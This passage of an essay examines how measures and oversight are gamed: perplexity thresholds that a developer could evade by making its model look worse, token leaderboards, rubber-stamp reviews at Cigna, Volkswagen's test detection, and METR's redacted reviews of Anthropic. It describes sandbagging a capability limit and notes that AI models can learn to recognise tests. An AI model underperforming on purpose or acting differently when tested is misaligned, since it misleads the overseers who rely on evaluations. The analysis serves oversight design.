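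Mowshowitz expects developers to take such thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find another way round it. If a model is plainly dangerous but below the threshold, he expects the developer to act anyway. That may lead to good decisions while the developer's judgement is good, but it removes much of the reason for setting a threshold in advance.

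### Perplexity as a common limit

A shared measure could leave each developer less room to choose its own method. For example, developers could agree on a series of capability limits for their models, possibly measured by perplexity, and each developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing the next limit.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is

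(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model assigns two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would bar developers from going below a set perplexity without safeguards.

Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark index. It doesn't require human graders or judgements about which tasks are hard. Predicting varied text well draws on grammar, facts and reasoning, so one number reflects many abilities. Perplexity also changes gradually during training, so a developer could see a limit approaching before it had a finished product. A model can't achieve a low perplexity on text it has never seen unless it predicts that text well.

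That last protection works in the wrong direction here, because a developer under a limit gains by making its model look worse, which is easy. It could train the model to give half of its probability to a meaningless symbol that never appears in real text. Every correct token would then get half its former probability, and the perplexity would double. The developer's product could skip the symbol and work as well as before. An inspector with access to the model would notice this quickly, but someone who saw only the reported perplexity would not.

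The choice of tokens also changes a model's perplexity, even without any trick. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each giving it a probability of 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰. The model that splits the passage into 250 tokens has a perplexity of 2^3.2, or about 9, while the one that splits it into 200 longer tokens has a perplexity of 2⁴, or 16. A developer near the limit would therefore prefer long tokens. Calculating perplexity per character solves this, since both models then score about 1.7, but developers would still have to agree on the text, because a model that predicts computer code better than any other might be ordinary at predicting novels.

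Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model capable, so a limit based on it would push developers towards methods that improve a model in other ways, such as reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can make the model much better at writing software or carrying out long projects without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

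This problem is harder to solve than the choice of tokens, because calculating perplexity more carefully doesn't help. A developer could report its perplexity honestly, stay exactly at the limit for a year and spend all of its computing power on reinforcement learning. The limit might still be worth having, because it would slow one important source of progress. But the more effort developers shifted to reinforcement learning, the less a model's perplexity would indicate about what it could do.

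## Performing the measured activity without its purpose

A company can report an accurate figure, under a definition that nobody disputes, for work that achieves nothing. If an employer orders staff to ask a chatbot 200 questions a month, an employee can comply by asking it for 200 jokes.

This kind of gaming requires only the time and money spent on the empty activity, and with AI the person doing it spends very little of either. An employee can leave an AI agent running on a pointless task over lunch, and the employer pays for the agent's usage.

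### Token leaderboards at Amazon and Meta

AI developers usually charge businesses by the token, so a company can easily count how many tokens each employee uses. By early 2026, several large technology companies were treating this count as a sign of how well their staff had adopted AI. Deliberately raising the count became known as "tokenmaxxing".

Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week and began tracking token use on internal leaderboards, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. In May, the Financial Times reported that some employees were automating unnecessary tasks with an in-house tool for building AI agents. Amazon said the figures played no part in performance reviews, but employees told the newspaper that managers looked at them anyway. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after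 managers complained they weren't using AI enough.

Amazon closed the leaderboard that month. Its official reason was that the leaderboard had succeeded in encouraging people to use AI. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff in a message, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI", according to HR Brew.

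A Meta employee built a leaderboard that tracked token use by more than 85,000 staff and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend" (Munis, 2026, *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*). In 30 days, staff used over 60 trillion tokens, an average of about 700 million each. The top user used 281 billion, about 400 times the average, which would have cost more than $1.4 million at list prices. The leaderboard disappeared two days after the press reported on it. Meta says the employee chose to take it down, while Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, says Meta removed it.

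Gergely also collected the most detailed accounts of how people inflate their AI use. An engineer at Microsoft described asking AI questions already answered in the documentation, and having it build prototypes of features they never intended to work on. At Salesforce, an on-screen counter showed engineers the minimum they should spend on AI tools, and many looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed slightly above the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising even if nobody's work changes.

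Companies had a reason to push employees to use AI. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, Roytburg (2026) quotes Gil Luria, a technology analyst who was worried by the reports from Amazon but also thinks most people won't try a new way of working without an incentive. One Meta engineer suspected that the company simply wanted more AI use, because records of it could help train Meta's next coding model. If so, even some of the pointless tasks served a purpose by producing training data, though the leaderboard suggested a different one.

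Almost all of this evidence comes from a small number of anonymous employees. Several admitted to cheating, which makes their accounts more believable, but employees who use AI for real work have no such story to tell journalists. No study has measured how much of the AI use at Amazon, Meta, Microsoft or Salesforce served no purpose.

High token use is not a reliable sign of gaming either. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. When an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual in a week, they made only about 10% more commits, which are saved changes to the code. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, the heavy weeks used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as the light ones. Some of the extra tokens may have gone to work such as research and planning, which may never produce a commit.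 In nearly nine out of ten survey evaluations of an AI agent, technical staff had also used it for work of this kind. A manager who looked for people with many tokens and few commits would therefore find some who were gaming the measure and some who were doing their jobs.

### What the companies changed

In September, Meta told its engineers in a memo that it "will not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*, reports that Meta called this a clarification and said it had always judged people by their contributions, which some employees disputed. According to 龙, in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, Meta wrote in the memo that 93% of code changes were made with help from AI agents and that adoption was not the goal. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*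 points out that Meta was also encouraging staff to try Hatch, its own unreleased agent, which uses more tokens than an ordinary chatbot.

Amazon's revised guidance for engineers, issued in October, calls token counts "deeply flawed" as a way to gauge productivity, according to *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026). It says that an engineer whose work doesn't benefit from AI has made "a finding, not a failing", and should explain why to a manager. But it also says that usage figures correlate well with useful output, and it encourages managers to compare the heaviest and lightest users on their teams. Low usage is now less risky for engineers but still carries some risk, so a cautious one might keep an agent running just to raise their token count.

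Other companies have gone from rewarding AI use to rationing it. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Uber and Walmart among those that now cap it, mainly because of cost. Total token use could then fall while useful work with AI grows.

Empty use is also counted in figures that outsiders rely on. The largest technology companies tell investors that customers and staff take up new computing capacity as fast as the companies can install it. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily* notes that the companies' own developers account for part of this demand. The article doesn't suggest that the demand is invented, but outsiders can't tell how much of it comes from agents doing unnecessary tasks.

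### A company that recorded every question

*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured empty AI use at a large medical-device company in China, using the full text and time of every question that about 5,000 employees asked the company's AI assistant. Only 14.8% of the employees tried the assistant in its first month. The company then required everyone to ask it at least 200 questions a month. It warned employees the first time they fell short and fined them 200 yuan for repeated failures.

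Three months later, 59.1% had used the assistant. A survey asking these employees whether they had ever used AI at work would have correctly found a fourfold rise. But in 12% of the cases where an employee used the assistant in a given month, they asked exactly 200 questions, and in 95% they asked no more than 220. Activity more than doubled in the last days of the month. Judging by their text, 31% of the questions either repeated one the same person had already asked that month or had nothing to do with work.

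The true share of empty questions could be higher, because the researchers counted only identically worded questions as repeats and counted a work question as genuine even if the employee had no use for the answer. A few of the repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but repeats clustered near the monthly deadline.

The company then halved the target. Some branches switched in July 2025, others later, and 15 kept the old target until at least the end of the year, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target reduced use by about 29 questions per employee per month, and 26 of those were repeated or off-task. Genuine questions fell by about three, which could be due to chance.

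Sales staff in branches that switched also sold about 7% more. This estimate is less certain because the sales data cover only eight branches, and the increase could be anywhere from roughly 1% to 13% within the margin of error. It is still a reason not to assume that empty activity is harmless, since the time employees spend on it has to come from something else.

The mandate probably got many people to try the assistant, although the researchers had no comparison group to confirm this. A target can help get people started and still be a poor measure of how much they use AI for real work.

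### Doctors' signatures at Cigna

Human review of automated decisions can be just as empty, with worse consequences, because the reviewer may be the only person who can catch a mistake before it affects someone. Many US states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the company refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, the American news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers.

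At Cigna, software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. Former employees said that doctors then signed off the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said it took ten seconds to do 50. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor refused 121,000 of them. The doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared these cases.

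Cigna could have truthfully told a regulator that a doctor had signed 100% of its refusals. Signing in bulk also changed which claims the company refused. A proper review could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without question. Once a refusal cost almost nothing, it became worthwhile to refuse small claims too. For one nerve test, Cigna expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and to save about $2.4 million.

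Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also pointed out that these reviews take place after treatment, so they don't stop anyone from getting care. The evidence against Cigna is still much stronger than the evidence on token use. It includes the company's own spreadsheets and an on-the-record account from the system's developer, a former executive, who said no doctor or nurse reviewed these cases. The records don't show how many of the refusals were wrong.

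The software was a simple matching algorithm more than a decade old, not AI in the current sense. Doctors had little reason to trust it beyond its list, but they still didn't check its results. With a more capable system that is usually right, a reviewer has a better excuse for not opening the file.

Appeals did little to expose the problem. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica later reported on, the chair of a congressional committee cited an overturn rate of about 80% for appealed denials of another type of claim, requests for approval before treatment. If 5% of patients appealed and 80% of them won, Cigna would reverse only 4% of its denials. An indicator based on reversals would then make the process look 96% accurate, even if most of the denials that nobody appealed were also wrong.

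Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, and in 2025 the judge allowed part of the case to continue. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to make any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and to consider the patient's own medical history. European data-protection law has a similar principle. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, explains that a company can't escape the limits on fully automated decisions by adding a token human review, because the reviewer must have the authority and knowledge to overrule the machine.

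### Reviewers who do read the file

Even conscientious reviewers miss many errors once they have seen the machine's answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower than the others, although they were free to ignore the advice.

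An earlier experiment gives a more direct estimate of how many errors reviewers catch. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system, 12 of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was correct about 45% of the time and the least experienced about 20%. The radiologists might have misjudged some of these scans without any suggestion, so the wrong suggestions didn't cause every mistake. But the radiologists knew researchers were studying their work and weren't scored on speed, so reviewers in an ordinary office may well do worse.

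### A thousand decisions with fifty errors

Suppose the insurer's AI decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong, and nobody knows which 50. A regulator requires an employee to sign every decision, and the employee signs them at Cigna's pace of 1.2 seconds each, finishing in 20 minutes. The insurer reports that people reviewed 100% of its AI's decisions, but all 50 errors remain.

The regulator then adds a minimum review time of five minutes per claim, so the insurer's software keeps each file open for five minutes before it accepts a signature. Reviewing the 1,000 files one at a time would take 83 hours, but with ten open at once the employee can finish in a little over eight. If the employee properly reads one file in ten, those 100 files will contain about five errors, and the employee will catch about two of them at the experienced radiologists' 45% rate.

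Finally, the regulator reasons that reviewers who never disagree with the AI can't be reading its decisions. Since the AI is wrong about 5% of the time, the regulator requires reviewers to overturn at least 5% of decisions. The employee waits for the timer and overturns 50 claims at random. On average, the AI was wrong on 2.5 of these and right on 47.5. The insurer meets all three requirements and ends up with 95 wrong decisions, almost twice as many as with no review.

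| How the employee reviews 1,000 claims | Signed | Open for five minutes | Overturned | AI errors caught | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs in bulk | 100% | no | 0% | 0 | 50 |
| Waits for the timer, reads one in ten | 100% | yes | 0.2% | about 2 | about 48 |
| Waits for the timer, overturns 50 at random | 100% | yes | 5% | about 2.5 | about 95 |
| Reads every file carefully | 100% | yes | 3.2% | about 22 | about 38 |

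The last row assumes that a careful employee catches errors at the same 45% rate and mistakenly overturns ten correct decisions. This employee does by far the most good but overturns only 32 decisions, which fails the 5% requirement. To comply, an employer would have to tell its best reviewer to overturn another 18.

An employee could also meet the requirement less harmfully by raising 50 payments by one euro each, which would leave all 50 errors in place. The regulator can't fix this by choosing better numbers for the three requirements, because none of them depends on whether the AI was right. To find out how many errors reviewers catch, someone has to know the correct answer for at least some claims, for example because they planted errors in them.

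### Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

English hospitals offer more evidence than any AI system on what happens when officials attach serious consequences to such measures. From 2001, the government rated hospital trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, from zero to three stars. Ratings depended heavily on waiting times, and the chief executive of a trust with no stars risked dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this approach "targets and terror" and collected evidence of gaming from official inspections, audits and surveys.

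Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had misreported response times, "correcting" them to bring them under eight minutes. The services also helped decide which calls counted as life-threatening, and the share they put in this category ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

In emergency departments, patients were supposed to leave or get a bed within four hours. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of meeting the target, because the four hours began only when the patient came in. The recorded times were accurate, but patients waited just as long and the ambulances couldn't answer other calls. Some hospitals also brought in extra staff and cancelled planned operations during the week in which the government measured performance. They did treat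 emergency patients faster that week, but their times were a poor guide to performance during the rest of the year.

The worst harm came from a waiting-time target for new outpatients. Bristol Eye Hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Its clinical director estimated that at least 25 patients lost some of their sight over two years as a result. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort, and an audit of new patients' waiting times would not have revealed it.

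Audits can themselves lose their purpose. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't judge the quality of the work, so they check the organisation's own systems for controlling it. The organisation responds by producing policies, records and signatures that an auditor can check. Power called the results "rituals of verification", which reassure the public without necessarily revealing much about the work. An organisation might leave this paperwork to a few specialists so that everyone else can carry on as before, or staff might start to organise their real work around what auditors want to see.

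Power's account explains why an insurer whose doctors sign refusals in bulk could pass an audit. But the account is an interpretation and includes no estimate of how often audits fail in this way. Some audits also check more than the paperwork. For example, the inspectors who examined the ambulance services found the altered times.

### Why the targets still shortened waits

Other researchers found that the English targets worked. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service but didn't enforce its targets in the same way. Waits for planned treatment fell in England relative to Scotland, with no apparent decline in other aspects of care.

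*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman, 2009) looked for gaming of the four-hour target in emergency departments. It tested whether hospitals had neglected unmeasured work or made waits look shorter than they were. It found that waiting times improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and found no evidence of the harmful side effects that critics had predicted.

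These results are compatible with Bevan and Hood's, partly because Kelman and Friedman didn't study ambulances or eye appointments, where some of the clearest gaming occurred. They also looked for patterns across hospitals, and such data might not reveal a few hospitals that held patients in ambulances. Bevan and Hood's sources were good for finding examples of gaming but much less suited to measuring its extent.

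The improvement was also too large for the known gaming to explain easily. Bevan and Hood cite official figures in which the share of emergency patients who stayed longer than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in early 2004. Even if a third of that fall had been false, the share would still have dropped by almost 12 percentage points. Bevan and Hood complained that the government had made too little effort to find out how much of the improvement was real, but they didn't claim that it was fictitious.

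A target can also do good while distorting decisions. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) uses the cluster of patients who left emergency departments just before the four-hour mark to estimate the target's effects. The target shortened the affected patients' stays by about 19 minutes. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more people to hospital, which cost money. But deaths among these patients fell by about 14%, and the paper identifies shorter waits as the most likely reason.

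The four-hour target had an advantage that most AI oversight indicators lack, because a shorter wait is good for the patient whatever the hospital's motive. A manager who cares only about the star rating still helps a patient by getting them treated in three hours and fifty minutes. A doctor's signature on a refusal, or the time a file stays open on a screen, helps nobody unless the doctor has read the file.

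Some measures of AI oversight are closer to the hospital target. The Cigna investigation began with a man whose insurer refused to pay for a $350 blood test. An outside doctor overturned the refusal seven months after the test. A limit on the wait for an independent decision would have helped him even if Cigna had met it only to satisfy a regulator, provided the outside doctor still had time to read his file.

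## Influencing the test and the people who check

An outside check can expose false figures and empty reviews, but it is much less useful if the organisation knows when it is being checked or has power over the checkers.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

US regulators tested new cars on rollers in a laboratory. A driver followed a published pattern of speeds while instruments measured the exhaust. For diesel cars, the hard part was limiting nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. The equipment that removes them can increase fuel use or wear out parts sooner.

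Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In the official test, a car on rollers speeds up and slows down for many minutes while nobody turns the wheel, which almost never happens on a road. When the readings matched the test, the software ran the emission controls fully, and the rest of the time it turned them down.

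In a 2014 study, Gregory Thompson and colleagues at West Virginia University fitted three diesel cars with portable emissions instruments and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so faulty instruments or unusually demanding roads probably did not explain the Volkswagens' high road emissions.

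Tests of three cars could not prove that anyone had cheated. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update that achieved little. It admitted cheating in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next diesel models without a proper explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software.

The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and more precise ones would have made no difference. As Issues in Science and Technology explains, Volkswagen adapted to the test rather than to the purpose of the rules, and AI models can learn to do the same without being told to.

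### Cleaner air on monitored days

People can recognise a test without special software if the authorities publish the dates. Many US monitors of airborne particles sample only once every six days, on a schedule that the Environmental Protection Agency announces in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, a 2021 paper, the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to examine pollution on the other five days.

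Particle pollution in the monitored areas was about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The weekly pattern of traffic and factory work can't explain this gap, because a six-day monitoring cycle falls on each weekday in turn. The gap was largest when a city was at high risk of breaking the federal limits. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped arrange the improvement. The satellite data could not show who had cut their emissions.

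The effect is small, partly because the average includes places where probably nobody reacted. If pollution is 1.6% lower on the one day in six when the monitors run, they understate the yearly average by about 1.3%. This matters only to a city close to the limit. With a limit of 12 micrograms per cubic metre, a city with a true average of 12.1 would record about 11.9 and comply.

### An announced inspection of human review

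An employer can change how its staff review AI decisions much faster than a city can clean its air. Suppose an insurer has ten reviewers who each check 160 refusals a day, spending three minutes on each one. A regulator gives a week's notice of an inspection. On the day, the insurer borrows 30 trained employees from other departments, so the 40 reviewers can spend twelve minutes on each of the day's 1,600 refusals.

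Suppose a careful reviewer catches 45% of an insurer's wrong refusals and a hurried one catches 10%. If reviews are careful only on the day the inspector comes, the inspector will report that the insurer catches 45%. That is correct for that day, but the average over a year of 250 working days is just over 10%. Some English hospitals did much the same when they brought in extra staff for the week when the government measured waiting times.

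The regulator could compare inspected days with other days, as Zou did. The insurer's own review log would be a poor source, but its payroll records would show 30 people moving into the review team for one day. Zou could use a satellite that the cities didn't control, but there is no equivalent for an office.

An insurer could also copy Volkswagen's method more directly. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, a regulator may submit fictitious claims with known mistakes. The invented claimants would have no earlier claims, payments or phone calls on file. Software could detect the missing history and send those claims to the insurer's best reviewer, even if the insurer didn't know the date of the inspection.

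### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Surprise visits and better disguised test cases don't help if the inspector has a reason to overlook what they find. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute must have a private auditor measure their emissions each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the customer.

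In a 2013 paper, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 under new rules and left the rest under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant | A central fund |
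| Fee | Whatever the two agreed | Fixed in advance |
| Second measurements as a check on the auditor | Not part of the system | At a random sample of plants |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | Yes, in the second year |

Engineers from independent institutions made the second measurements, called back-checks, by visiting a plant soon after the auditor and testing for the same pollutants at the same place. The researchers also arranged back-checks at plants under the old rules, so that they could assess the accuracy of the auditors' reports in both groups.

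Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, like the pollution figures of Chinese cities. This suggests that some auditors wrote down a compliant number without measuring anything.

The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference came from the rules and not from better auditors.

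The plants also reduced their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Penalties hadn't changed, but they were now based on more honest reports, which led plants to pollute less. Under the old rules, the regulator would have learned very little from a fall in reported pollution.

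The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. The fixed fee was also well above what plants had usually paid. An auditor paid less than measuring costs has a reason to invent readings, even without pressure from the plant. Random assignment alone might therefore achieve less. Gujarat nevertheless introduced it for environmental audits in 2015.

Some AI audits are arranged much as Gujarat's were under the old rules. New York City employers choose and pay the auditors who test their hiring software for bias, and the law doesn't provide for a repeat test. An auditor may not have a financial interest in the employer or the software company, but the audit fee doesn't count as one. The published audits may be accurate, but Gujarat's old reports also seemed accurate until somebody took a second measurement.

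### Automatic monitors in China

A regulator can also have fewer people handle a reading before publication. China replaced manual air quality reports with automatic monitors, and cities switched at different times. In a 2022 paper, Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu used these differences in timing to compare each city's figures just before and just after its own switch.

Reported concentrations of PM10 particles rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Satellite measurements showed no matching jump, so the air hadn't suddenly become dirtier. If the new figures were right, the old ones had been about 26% too low. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that people had protected themselves less than they would have with accurate figures. Differences between the old and new instruments might explain some of the jump, but the earlier bunching just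 below the "blue sky" cut-off makes deliberate underreporting a likely cause of much of it.

Officials could still interfere with the air that reached the instruments. In Xi'an, a court convicted local environment officials who had stuffed cotton gauze into the intakes of automatic monitors. Blocking an intake is harder to hide than changing a number in a spreadsheet, because somebody has to visit the monitor and the readings drop at that station but not at its neighbours.

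Automation helped because the readings bypassed the cities. An insurer's review log is also automatic, but it runs on the insurer's computers, using software the insurer can rewrite. If a regulator required automatic logs but left them under the insurer's control, it would prevent very little besides honest typing errors.

### Argentina's inflation figures

A consumer price index needs people to choose the shops, collect the prices and decide how to combine them, and a government that employs those people can replace them. In 2007, a presidential election year, Argentina's government was worried about rising prices. Officials pressured the national statistics institute, INDEC, and demanded confidential information about the shops in its survey. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index, resisted and lost the post. The case is a counterexample to Campbell's view that the cost-of-living index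 was relatively immune to distortion.

The government had a financial as well as a political reason to want a low figure. Payments on much of its debt rose with the official index, so each point of inflation that INDEC failed to report saved the government money at the expense of bondholders.

The economist Alberto Cavallo measured the gap with prices that supermarkets published online. Between October 2007 and March 2011, his index rose by about 20% a year, while the official one rose by about 8%. Over three years, those rates would raise prices by 73% and 26%. Cavallo used only one large supermarket per country, which is a narrow sample, but the same method gave results close to the official figures in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela.

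In 2011 Argentina's government also fined private economists who published higher inflation figures. Opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, responded by publishing an average of the private estimates. The International Monetary Fund censured Argentina in 2013 over the quality of its data and lifted the censure in 2016, after a new government had rebuilt the index.

INDEC kept its name and official status throughout, so publication by a statistical office is only weak protection against manipulation. INDEC's manipulation came to light because anyone could look up the price of milk. If a government pressed its statistical office to raise the reported share of firms that use AI, outsiders would find it much harder to produce a rival figure, because they can't see inside the firms.

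### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, the organisation that reviews Anthropic's risk reports, doesn't depend on the company for money the way Gujarat's auditors depended on the plants. METR relies mainly on donations and accepts none from employees of the leading AI developers. It has taken no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free tokens from them. Anthropic's power over METR lies in deciding what METR's staff may see and how much of it they may publish, and those terms changed considerably during 2026.

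METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes the terms on which METR reviewed that section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic shared non-public documents, including an internal review and some results of its monitoring for faster research. A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to remove sensitive information from METR's text and to veto publication, but it did neither. For an earlier review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also read the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, and could comment on the cuts.

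The access was useful because it let METR read the questions in a survey of 16 employees, which was the main basis for Anthropic's conclusion. The most important question asked whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, the survey would have recorded 16 answers of "unlikely".

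The survey's wording also leaned toward lower risk. Its introduction described it as a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five employees nevertheless gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted those five, but not the other eleven, to clarify what they had meant. Even if every conversation was fair, this procedure could correct only the mistakes that made the model look too capable. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and expected the company to fix this in a revised report.

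METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of such automation. It judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. METR had no reason to think the company had strongly pressured the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

METR had less information for its October review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could again veto or redact the review, and again made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved one part of its method after Anthropic commented, but kept all its conclusions.

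By then, METR was already working under broader terms on another project. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six people received company equipment and desks, but Anthropic could still require them to remove certain sensitive findings. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that Anthropic could no longer block publication of the risk analysis.

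Bot Mutiny describes how much work went into the November assessment, which found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data.

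| | May | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What METR worked from | The risk report, supporting documents and answers from staff | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data, documents and interviews |
| Payment from Anthropic | None | None | None, apart from free tokens |
| Anthropic could veto publication | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic could redact the review | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What it redacted | Nothing | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
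| What readers could not check | Individual survey answers and internal monitoring data | The full internal report and the data behind it | Most of the evidence that METR relied on |

An indicator that counted redactions would rank the October review above the November one, even though readers have more reason to rely on the November review. The October review had no redactions because METR had seen little that Anthropic hadn't already written up. In November, METR saw far more and reached an independent judgement on the company's own data, though it could tell readers less about what it had seen.

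### What the redactions cost

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is reasonable, because if the evidence reveals which methods made research faster, publishing it could speed up the process METR was investigating. But Anthropic would want to keep such information from its competitors even if it were harmless, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence is dangerous and how much is only commercially sensitive.

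METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they covered. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This makes withholding it more serious, because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

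The public version also leaves out the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration, which Anthropic redacted. Mowshowitz regrets the redaction, and takes METR to be implying that its private case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on it.

In September, one of METR's own researchers, writing in a personal capacity, had warned against depending on this kind of trust. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement. Accountants can audit a company's books in private because accounting has settled rules, and another accountant would probably reach a similar answer. Cotra points out that AI has no settled methods for measuring whether systems might undermine human control, and that companies don't make standard claims about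 risk that an outsider could verify.

A committee of the British Parliament has tried to obtain the missing evidence. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, on 4 December, broadly accepting METR's conclusions but refusing to supply the unredacted report. White conceded that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He rightly argued that a reason not to publish something is not necessarily a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. Confidential disclosure would carry some risk of a leak, but it would let somebody other than METR and Anthropic examine the evidence, if the committee could find specialists to interpret it.

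### An evaluator that needs to be invited back

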